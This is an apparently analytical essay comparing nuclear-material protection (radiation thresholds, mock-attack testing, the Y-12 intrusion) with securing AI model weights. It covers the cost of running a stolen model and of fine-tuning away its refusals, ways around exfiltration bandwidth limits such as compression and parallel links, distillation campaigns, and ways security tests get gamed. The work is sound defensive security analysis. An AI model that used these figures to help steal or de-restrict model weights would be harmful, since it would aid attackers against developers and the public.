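A dose of 4 to 5 gray is often fatal without treatment. At 1 gray per hour, a thief standing 1 metre away would take 4 to 5 hours to receive it. Someone who finished in half an hour would absorb 0.5 gray, and four people taking equal turns would absorb about 0.13 gray each. Holding the fuel closer would increase the dose, but long tools or a shielded container would reduce it. Even a fatal dose of 4 to 5 gray usually takes weeks to kill, so a suicidal thief could still complete the theft.

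A Los Alamos study from the early 1980s examined the theft of a Category I quantity of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in research-reactor fuel that just met the threshold. *A Reevaluation of Physical Protection Standards for Irradiated HEU Fuel*, by Lyman and Kuperman, reports that the study estimated a total dose of about 0.5 gray for careful thieves who took five hours and 1 gray for hurried ones who took two.

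To stop a thief during the theft, the radiation would have to disable him within minutes. *Used Fuel Storage Security* (Durán, Garrett and Garrett, 2010) cites research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory which found that doses of 25 gray and above do this. The laboratory judged that a rate of about 100 gray per hour at 1 metre would significantly affect a thief's performance. A thief at that distance would receive 25 gray in 15 minutes, compared with 25 hours at the official threshold.

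### Where the number came from

Accounts of the threshold's purpose differ. Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, traced the threshold to a US rule of 1969 in *Report on the Self-Protection Criterion*, a memorandum answering a request of April 1979. Staff in his office recalled that the aim had been to deter thieves rather than disable them. The rule was written with a single, rather unsophisticated thief in mind. The Los Alamos study supposed instead that the dose was meant to be high enough to stop a group from finishing the theft.

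The Department of Energy used the same number for a third reason. As Durán and colleagues explain, the department's guidance took 3.5 gray as the dose that kills half the people exposed to it. The department assumed that a thief would receive this dose within three hours and rounded the resulting rate to 1 gray per hour. This calculation shows when the radiation would probably kill a thief, but not whether he would get away with the fuel first.

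### Proposals to raise the threshold

Denton concluded that the threshold was no longer appropriate. By 1979 the NRC expected several determined attackers, who could share the dose, bring shielding and ignore the danger to themselves. Denton made an exception for power-station fuel, because even a determined group was unlikely to have the shielded casks needed to remove it without serious injury. Research-reactor fuel generally gave off less than 2 gray per hour, and often less than 1.

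In 1982 Victor Gilinsky, then an NRC commissioner, called the threshold "a meaningless number without technical justification". Two years later the NRC said it would re-examine the technical basis, but it kept the number. In 2002 Lyman and Kuperman proposed a threshold high enough to disable thieves before they could finish, which few if any research reactors could have met. They cited the reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Missouri, whose licences allowed 29 kg and 45 kg of highly enriched uranium but which needed only Category II protection as long as less than 5 kg was below the existing radiation threshold.

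The main argument against raising the threshold was the cost. Denton counted 23 research and other non-power reactors that were allowed to hold Category I quantities, and expected that raising the threshold significantly would bring most of them under the stricter rules. Lyman and Kuperman wrote that the NRC feared those rules would make most such reactors shut down. They suggested that the government pay for better security in the meantime, in return for a firm commitment to switch to low-enriched fuel. This would have covered the cost without relying on radiation that does not stop thieves.

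### A barrier that fades

After two or three decades, most of the radiation outside used fuel comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. If caesium-137 dominates, a dose rate of 10 gray per hour falls to 5 after 30 years and to 1 after about a century. The amount of plutonium in the fuel hardly changes in that time. A power-station fuel assembly with 450 kg of uranium might contain 4.5 kg of plutonium, more than twice the Category I limit, so its category could rise as its radiation falls.

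Durán and colleagues extended older calculations and found that power-station fuel drops below the threshold after about 100 to 150 years, depending on the type of reactor. Their newer estimate was about 70 years, because the newer dose rates were about half the older ones and halving the dose rate brings the date forward by one caesium half-life, or 30 years. The fuel's radiation stops being strong enough to disable a person within the first decade. Since US planners were considering storage for up to 300 years, Durán and colleagues advised giving no credit for self-protection in very long storage.

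Research reactors can lose the concession within months. Denton warned that some operators might run their reactors solely to keep the fuel radioactive enough to qualify. In a later draft rule, the NRC's staff tried to reduce this incentive by letting operators average the dose rate over all their used fuel, provided no single piece fell below 0.5 gray per hour. An operator who no longer met the threshold would have 90 days to introduce full Category I protection. Dalnoki-Veress (2009) recommended removing the fuel of a typical research reactor after five months instead.

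Because radiation decays predictably, a regulator can calculate when the fuel in a store will fall below any chosen threshold and require stronger protection from that date. This will matter more if the NRC adopts its June 2026 proposal to let separate fuel stores match their security to their "risk profile", because the risk of theft will change while the fuel is in storage.

### Running one copy of a stolen model

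AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models, have their own fast memory. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, fills about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight accelerators of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes, so it can hold the model with about 500 gigabytes left for the text the model is processing. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 11 accelerators, and at half a byte they would need three.

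Some models are larger. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. A 5-terabyte file would need 27 accelerators, or four servers of this type. Four servers would be inconvenient for a criminal group, but they are still a very small data centre.

A thief could rent the hardware instead of buying it. Prices vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, but $4 per accelerator per hour is a reasonable working assumption. The eight-accelerator server would then cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for 30 days. RAND's lone professional, with a budget of $10,000, could run it for 13 days, and a syndicate with $1 million could run it for more than three years. At three times the price, the syndicate could still run it for more than a year. RAND's budgets are for the theft itself, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief could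 spend afterwards.

Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or two trillion for this model. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the server can produce up to 1,600 tokens a second, for about half a cent per thousand. This is close to RAND's 2024 estimate. Real servers are often slower, although models that use only some of their parameters for each token can be faster.

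### Running a million copies or training further

If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the server can run 32 copies at once. That might be enough for a hacking campaign or for detailed advice on a biological weapon. A million copies would need about 250,000 accelerators and cost $1 million an hour.

Further training depends just as much on scale. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model. If 15 million tokens were enough to remove the model's refusals, the server could finish in about eight hours, provided the thief used a method that trains only a small set of added numbers. Changing every weight would need several times as much memory. A serious attempt to improve the model might take 10²⁵ operations, or about a century on the same server.

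| Use of the stolen model | Accelerators | Time | Rental cost at $4 an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 8 | 8 hours | About $250 |
| Running up to 32 copies | 8 | 30 days | About $23,000 |
| Training with 10²⁵ more operations | 10,000 | 29 days | About $28 million |
| Running a million copies | 250,000 | 30 days | About $720 million |

The protection from the hardware barrier therefore depends on why the model is dangerous. The barrier hardly slows a terrorist who wants advice on a pathogen. It seriously hinders someone who wants to automate a large research programme, but the likely thieves in that case are states and rival developers, which may already have the chips.

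### What US chip rules add

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, controls sales of advanced chips. It both loosened and tightened its policy during 2026. In January it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions include testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote access. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them could hold the one-terabyte model.

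Chinese companies may also have obtained better chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce a rule requiring licences for AI chips worldwide. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had then acquired Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. BIS (2026) stated in guidance of May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy had never covered companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, because the licence requirement for them predated the worldwide rule.

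The November rule deals with rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, licences have been required for advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS says the rule is meant to prevent the use of remote computing in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

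This rule should make it harder for a Chinese company to run a stolen model at scale, or to train it much further, on foreign hardware. It probably does little about a single server, which is unlikely to count as "significant". It also does not cover a criminal group based in Europe, and it cannot remove chips already in China.

A developer cannot rely on this barrier to last either. The government can loosen the rules again, as it did in January, and computing tends to get cheaper. If the price halved every two and a half years, it would fall to a tenth in about eight years, whereas the radiation from caesium-137 takes a century to fall that far.

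### The size of the file

A thief has to copy a model's weights before running it. Copying 2 terabytes takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many home connections reach, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic therefore gives the developer time to notice the theft, much as a wall gives guards time to reach a vault.

A thief can get the file out sooner by compressing it. If the 2 terabytes contain one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a version at 4 bits each fills half a terabyte and takes 46 days to send at 1 megabit per second. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful. The limit also has to apply to all connections combined, because ten links at 1 megabit per second each would carry the full file out in under three weeks.

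Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of its network. It expects this to make theft slower and easier to detect, but does not present it as an absolute barrier. It also has technical controls that prevent anyone from saving the weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Without such controls, a thief could avoid the slow connection by first moving the weights somewhere with a faster one.

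### The limit in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at the edge of each weight enclave, the isolated area that holds a protected model. An intruder who controlled the software inside could not raise the limit, and would be slowed by it even if nobody detected the intrusion. Their draft sets no figure, so each company has to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

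The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Whether this is true depends on how the company uses the model. Suppose an enclave with 10,000 accelerators produces 2 million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token. This output needs a connection of 64 megabits per second, which could also transfer 2 terabytes of weights out of the enclave in less than three days.

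Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the enclave's output. The enclave can remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, combine results, or send out only a broad plan for an experiment, which less capable models elsewhere on the protected network carry out. If nine tenths of the output stayed inside, an output limit just high enough for the rest would mean that stealing the weights took 29 days. The draft acknowledges that a company that can't reduce its output enough needs other controls.

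The strongest attackers RAND describes can spend years on an operation, so even a transfer that takes 185 days may not stop them. To make the theft of 2 terabytes take ten years, the developer would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 51 kilobits per second, roughly the full text output of one server with eight accelerators. A shorter delay could protect a lead over competitors, but it would not stop a thief from eventually getting the model's help with a pathogen.

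A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and drives that hold several terabytes fit in a pocket. The limit is therefore useful only if the company also controls devices and searches people as they leave.

Slow connections most hinder training at several sites. During training, each site calculates corrections to the model's weights and shares them with the others. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 2 terabytes. Developers normally exchange corrections at every training step, which might mean every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take about half a year.

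The draft also forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a developer could still train across sites using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, with corrections carried between sites on physical media once a day. They do not claim that this would work as well as current methods, and they ask for other ideas. A developer that didn't want to take this risk would have to build one site large enough for the whole training run, and decide to do so years in advance.

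### Which barriers justify lighter protection

A thief cannot take irradiated fuel without its radiation, and an inspector can measure that radiation. This makes radiation a fair reason for lighter protection against theft, as long as it is strong enough to stop someone. The radiation from heavy power-station fuel is strong enough when the fuel has just left the reactor, but becomes too weak within a decade. Radiation of 1 gray per hour from research-reactor fuel is too weak to stop a thief.

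File size and the need for hardware are also properties of the asset, but a thief can compress the weights and pay for the hardware. Even if a model were so large that only a few organizations could run it, those organizations would include the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, and a criminal group that could not run the model could still sell it to one of them. This weakens the argument a developer might make for protecting such a model less, even if it were dangerous only in millions of copies.

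The developer adds the outbound limit, and the government adds the chip rules. A developer should count the limit towards reaching a security level, but not as a reason to choose a lower one. Otherwise it could use the limit to justify weaker protection and later raise the limit to speed up its research. The IAEA's analysis of sabotage likewise does not count existing security. Chip rules are an even weaker reason for a lower level, because a developer does not control them and cannot get the weights back if the rules change after a theft.

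## What changes when the stolen thing can be copied

Several facts about nuclear material help make physical protection effective. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, and each kilogram is in one place at a time, so guards know which places to protect. Operators can detect missing material by measuring what remains, and police can sometimes recover it. Theft is also one of the few short routes to a bomb for a group without a state's industrial resources.

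These facts mostly do not hold for model weights. Frontier models are scarce because few companies can afford to train one, but a thief can duplicate a stolen file at almost no cost, so the scarcity ends with the first theft. A developer usually keeps copies on many machines, and if someone steals one, the developer still has the model. Rivals can also acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

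### One complete copy is enough

The nuclear category table uses quantity because more material makes more weapons. A group with 20 kg of plutonium could build several bombs, but 200 g is not enough for one. A thief with one complete copy of a model can make a thousand more, so stealing a second copy adds almost nothing to the danger. The thief's hardware limits how many copies can run at once, however many files were stolen.

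The number of copies still matters to the developer, because each copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model. If every site with a copy has an independent 3 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the risk of at least one theft is 3 percent with one site and about 26 percent with ten. Dividing plutonium among ten stores also creates ten targets, but each store holds only a tenth of the material, while every site with a copy of the weights holds the whole model. A model is therefore about as safe as its least secure copy, and deleting spare copies is one of the easiest ways to protect it.

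A smuggler who sells plutonium no longer has it, but someone who steals model weights can sell copies to several buyers, keep using the weights and publish them a year later. One successful thief can therefore supply every attacker who has the hardware to run the model.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear operators find losses by accounting. An operator takes the amount in store at the start of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left and compares the result with a new measurement. If a store began with 40 kg of plutonium, received 10 kg and shipped 12 kg, it should contain 38 kg. If it contains 36 kg, the missing 2 kg is a Category I quantity.

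Material accounting works best for sealed items that staff can count. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year as solutions and powders, a measurement error of 1 percent amounts to 80 kg, or forty times the Category I threshold. An employee who took a few grams at a time might go unnoticed for years. But the plutonium would still be physically missing, and better instruments could reveal the loss.

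An inventory of weights will not reveal a theft, because the original files are all still there. For the same reason, the IAEA's term for theft, "unauthorized removal", fits badly. The evidence is in records of who opened the files and how much data left the network, and an intruder with enough control over the machines may be able to alter those records. Without reliable records, the developer might learn of the theft only when the model turns up somewhere else, and might never learn of it if a state used the model secretly for its own research.

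Copying also limits what recovery can achieve. If 4 kg of plutonium is missing and police find 4 kg with the same mixture of isotopes, the danger from that theft is over. If police seize a drive containing stolen weights, they have found one copy. They can question the thief and search his other machines, but they cannot show that he never sent the file to anyone, so the developer has to assume that someone else still has the model.

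### Detection, delay and response

A nuclear site is designed so that guards can interrupt a theft. If thieves need 20 minutes to escape after the first alarm and guards need 12 minutes to arrive, the guards get there in time. If the alarm sounds only when the thieves have 8 minutes of work left, the guards arrive too late, even with the same barriers. Barriers that slow the thieves before anyone has detected them don't help the guards.

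The same timing calculation applies to weights, but the deadline is stricter. Nuclear guards who arrive late can still pursue the thieves, so US rules for Category II material require early detection rather than prevention. A developer has to stop the transfer before the thief has a usable copy. Pursuit is no use after that, so a dangerous model cannot have an equivalent of Category II protection.

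A limit on outgoing data can delay a thief far longer than any wall. At 1 megabit per second, copying 2 terabytes takes 185 days. If monitoring has a 2 percent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, it has about a 98 percent chance of noticing it before it ends. A compressed copy that takes 46 days lowers that chance to about 61 percent. At 1 gigabit per second, the full 2 terabytes takes under five hours, and the chance of noticing in time is well below 1 percent.

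These figures assume that each day brings an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic. A transfer disguised well enough to evade monitoring on the first day will probably still evade it on the hundredth. Delay helps most when the developer uses the time to look in different ways, for example with a separate team or separately built sensors.

Once the thief has a complete copy, the developer can still close the route the thief used, protect its next model and warn the government. It can also use its own copy to find software flaws and help fix them before the thief exploits them, but it can do much less to stop the thief from using the stolen copy for help with pathogens.

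### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also pay to use the model instead of stealing its weights. It writes a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use "distillation" loosely for training on a stronger model's outputs. Strictly, the term means training one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to each possible next word.

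In September 2026, three US agencies (the FBI, the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

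The companies reached the models partly through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. Teams shared premium subscriptions to save money, and software switched to another route when a developer blocked one. Anthropic had described similar methods in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers.

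The agencies advised developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share information about them, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could damage a rival's training data, but they would also mislead any customer the developer wrongly suspected.

Some details in the advisory are questionable. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so it could at most have contributed to later versions. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thought Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect K3. These doubts concern particular models and do little to weaken the general finding, which Anthropic had reported independently for three of the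 six companies.

### How much of a model distillation reproduces

Distillation can reproduce nearly all of a model's ability on a narrow task. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, tried to copy the mathematical ability of a Qwen3 model. Training on text that the model had written recovered 96 percent of that ability. Training on all of the model's scores for possible next words recovered 56 percent, and training on the scores for only the most likely words recovered 12 percent. Developers who hide these scores, as they often do, must still give paying customers the text.

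Distillation into a small model works less well for harder tasks. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports experiments that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from three commercial models. The small model's accuracy on school-level problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On competition problems it reached only 12 to 16 percent, compared with 11 percent after training on questions and final answers alone. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped, though less than training on the full reasoning. Showing customers only summaries therefore makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it.

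The size of the student model matters too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. R1 was easy to learn from because DeepSeek let users see its full reasoning.

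Epoch AI guessed from this and other patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it. The White House similarly said in an April 2026 memorandum that models from distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* (2026), the memorandum added that these models can perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

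Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. The three agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it is the core of those companies' strategy. Lambert regards it as a way to start training a model in a new field, which the company must follow with a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation's influence is declining as that later work grows. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls the effect oversold. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies without large businesses to supply them with data.

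The sceptics have the stronger argument on the public evidence. Millions of requests show that the companies wanted the outputs, but not how much the outputs improved their models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated use of American outputs but also leave the size of the improvement unclear. The agencies may have intelligence that would settle the question.

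Distillation also leaves out much of what makes a stolen model dangerous. The distiller's requests pass through the developer's filters. If the filters block questions about pathogens, the student model will learn little about pathogens from the answers. Distillation could still make it better at biology in general. A distiller who defeats the filters can also collect answers they were meant to block, but only to the questions he thinks to ask.

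### Stealing the method

Instead of copying one model, a rival could steal the knowledge needed to build such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a new way to clean training data or a cheaper way to run a finished model.

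The paper lists 44 methods of attack, most of them from RAND's earlier study. Six are new, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, obtaining knowledge from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts consulted worried most about people. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, because success depends more on a careless employee or a badly configured system than on the attacker's skill.

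RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same attacker classes as SL1 to SL5. They add to the measures that protect weights, and each level includes the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | Private test versions of models, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | OC2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for staff |
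| ISL3 | OC3 | Formal compartments, labelled documents, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Encryption between compartments, planted false details to trace leaks, strict travel policies |
| ISL5 | OC5 | Nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A compartment is a group of people and files that the rest of the company cannot see into. Compartments are central to this scheme because an insight has no single location to guard. Under RAND's SL2, a company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, but it can't confine an insight this way because the insight may be in code, meeting notes and the heads of fifty researchers.

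An insight can also fit on a page of text, which takes about a fortieth of a second to send even at 1 megabit per second. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

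The higher levels would be hard on a research company, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields, and strict compartments prevent that. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary against states and would be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left that decision to each company, and accepted that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

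Some insights spread without theft. Epoch AI recounts that several other companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first. Once competitors know that something works, they know where to spend their effort. But a method is little use without computing power, data and skilled people, and Epoch AI doubted that copying methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

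### Whether the other routes make strong protection pointless

A developer might ask why it should spend heavily on guarding a model's weights if a rival can query the model, hire its designers or overhear their ideas. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists several ways in which American work reaches Chinese models, including distillation, smuggled computing power, espionage and returning employees. Guarding the weights does not prevent most of these.

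The objection would be convincing if all the routes led to the same place at the same speed, but they differ considerably.

| Route | What the rival needs | Time until it is useful | What the rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A way in, and hardware to run the model | Days | The whole model, without the developer's filters |
| Distillation | Accounts, a capable model of its own and hardware to train it | Weeks to months | Some abilities, mainly those it asked about |
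| Stealing methods | Researchers, data and a large training budget | Months or longer | Help in building this model and later ones |

Distillation is cheap compared with a state's hacking operation. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, which would cost $80,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million tokens. Even the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have obtained from Claude would cost $2 million at that price. A rival that only wants a better commercial product may therefore not bother to steal the weights.

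A terrorist group or criminal gang may be able to rent a server and run a stolen model, but it probably can't train a competitive one from purchased answers or stolen research notes. For these attackers, stealing a closed model's weights is still the quickest way to get its abilities, at least until an open-weight model catches up. Similarly, highly enriched uranium needs guarding even though a state can build its own enrichment plant, because a terrorist group can't build one.

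The value of protecting the weights from a rival state depends on how long the rival would take to catch up without stealing them. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead, and the rival could catch up in five months through distillation and copied methods. Theft would let it catch up almost at once, so guarding the weights preserves five months of the lead. Spending more to delay a theft from five months to five years would add nothing to that lead, although it might still be worthwhile if the model could help someone make a weapon. If distillation and copied methods took only two weeks, guarding the weights would do little for the lead, and the developer should deal with those routes first.

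The case for strong protection is clearest for a model that the developer never releases. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so they can only steal its weights or the methods used to build it.

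## Testing protection with mock attacks

A company has to test whether the protection around its model weights works. An inspector can confirm that a fence, an alarm and a guard are in place without learning whether together they would stop an attacker. For this reason, the NRC has staged mock armed attacks on nuclear plants, known as force-on-force exercises, since 1982. AI developers hire specialists to try to break into their networks for the same reason.

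### How a US exercise runs

US law requires the NRC to test each nuclear power plant with mock attacks at least once every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these exercises worked in 2025. That year, the agency followed the same cycle at the two fuel facilities it regulates that have Category I material.

Planning for a mock attack starts with the design basis threat, which limits the number of attackers and what they can carry. NRC inspectors spend a week at the site. They study the guards' positions, walk the grounds and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command.

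Each scenario has a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the used fuel in its pool. For example, if either of two pumps could cool the core, the attackers would have to disable both. At a fuel facility, the attackers may instead try to steal Category I material.

The inspectors return after two weeks, or three weeks starting in 2027, according to an NRC background paper. In the meantime, the mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed plan and rehearse it. The plant's owner prepares instructions for the controllers, who act as referees and keep the exercise safe. The owner can also challenge anything in a scenario that seems unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

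One team of guards takes part in the exercise while another protects the plant. The mock attackers and defenders fire blanks, and laser equipment records the hits. The attackers succeed if they reach everything in the target set and simulate destroying it.

In 2025 the NRC rated an exercise effective if the guards carried out their strategy properly and protected the target set. It rated an exercise marginal if the attackers destroyed part of the set before the guards stopped them, and ineffective if the strategy failed. An exercise was indeterminate if something, such as a serious mistake by the controllers, distorted it too much for the NRC to judge.

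When an exercise exposes a deficiency, inspectors stay at the site until temporary measures cover it (NRC, 2013). The NRC then reviews the owner's plan for a permanent fix.

### The record since 1991

*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) gives results for the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service (2012) covers the early years of the current programme, and the NRC's report covers 2025.

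| Period | Tests | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1998 | 57 plants | 27 plants failed to stop the attackers |
| Start of the present programme to 2010 | 136 inspections, usually with three attacks each | 10 attacks destroyed a complete target set |
| 2025 | 18 inspections, with 33 completed exercises | 30 effective, 1 marginal, 2 ineffective |

In the 1990s, 47 percent of the plants tested failed. The rate was later at most about 7 percent up to 2010 and 11 percent in 2025, counting every defeat as a different inspection. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year. Lyman estimates that about 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. Eight failures in eight years would be near the bottom of that range if the NRC inspected about as many sites each year as it did in 2025.

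The NRC has objected that the exercises of the 1990s "were not pass-fail exams" and were meant to find weaknesses. But if mock attackers could have caused a meltdown, the plant was vulnerable, whatever the purpose of the exercise.

The early tests were also fairly easy. GAO read all 80 reports from 1991 to 2001 and found that owners had up to 12 months' notice. In at least 45 cases, the plant had strengthened its defences or given its guards extra training for the exercise. One NRC official said 52 of the first 55 exercises used more guards than the plants' security plans provided for. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and their weapons were unrealistic. The 47 percent figure therefore probably understates how many plants were vulnerable on an ordinary day.

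The NRC suspended the programme after September 2001 and relaunched it in November 2004, with better trained attackers, laser equipment and a stronger design basis threat. Failures became much rarer even though the test was harder, which is good evidence that the plants had improved.

Exercises also reveal problems that inspectors miss on paper. GAO watched one at a plant whose defences looked impressive. Attackers entered the protected area in all three scenarios and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already shot them. The owner spent another $37 million in six months, raising guard posts for a better view, demolishing buildings that could have hidden attackers and putting more guards inside. The plant then passed a second inspection, although the laser equipment showed that several guards were firing from too far away.

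### How a site can pass without being secure

The NRC tells a plant the date of its exercise in advance, for safety and to give it time to arrange a second team of guards. By 2006 the notice was down to 8 to 12 weeks. But GAO saw the NRC use the same schedule of day and night attacks each time, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began. So the guards could guess roughly when to expect them.

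Guards can also learn the maximum number of attackers to expect in a test. At the plant that later spent $37 million, some guards left their outdoor posts once they had accounted for the maximum number in the design basis threat. This left nobody covering a breach in the perimeter, and real attackers might have sent more people through it.

The mock attackers may also lack independence. Plant owners used to assemble the teams, often with guards from the site under test, according to the NRC paper *Force on Force*. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, later hired the security company Wackenhut to supply attackers nationwide. Wackenhut also guarded about half of US nuclear plants, according to an inquiry at the NRC, so its attackers would often have tested its own guards. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) called this "a blatant conflict of interest".

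The industry still manages the mock attackers. The institute runs one team, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run another. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both, but the exercise's independence has depended heavily on the NRC writing the scenarios.

Even an independent scenario is of little use if the guards see it first. In June 2003, two guards at Y-12, a Department of Energy site in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, saw computer simulations of the four planned attacks shortly before an exercise. The modelling had predicted that the guards would lose at least two, but they won all four. The department's inspector general considered the results tainted, and heard from current and former guards that cheating at the site went back to the 1980s.

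### The intrusion at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists aged 57, 63 and 82 entered Y-12 on foot. They cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the building that holds the uranium, where they painted slogans, splashed blood and hit the wall with hammers. They had no firearms and did not get inside the building. The guards, who trained to defeat heavily armed attackers, did not stop the activists before they reached the wall.

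Sensors detected the activists, but the site had so many false alarms that the guards did not respond urgently. A camera covering that part of the perimeter had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The inspector general's report on the intrusion described "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms.

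A force-on-force exercise would probably not have revealed these problems, because guards who expect an attack take alarms seriously and a site can repair its cameras beforehand. GAO reported in 2003 that the department required an exercise at each of its nuclear facilities every year, compared with about one every eight years at NRC plants. The more frequent schedule did not prevent the break-in at Y-12.

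Short unannounced checks, such as triggering one sensor at night and timing the response, suit this kind of failure better. They have to stay small because the guards carry loaded weapons.

RAND's security levels assume that a system able to stop a strong attacker will also stop a weaker one. The Y-12 case suggests that this is true only if the everyday parts of the system work. An AI developer could protect its weights with specialized hardware and still miss an intrusion because its staff had stopped reading the alerts.

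### What the NRC changed in 2026

In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute then asked the agency to stop running force-on-force exercises and let the plants run them. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper from February, instead proposed two NRC exercises in each three-yearly inspection. Plants could write the detailed scenarios, but the NRC would still choose the target sets and routes of attack, and would have to approve the scenarios.

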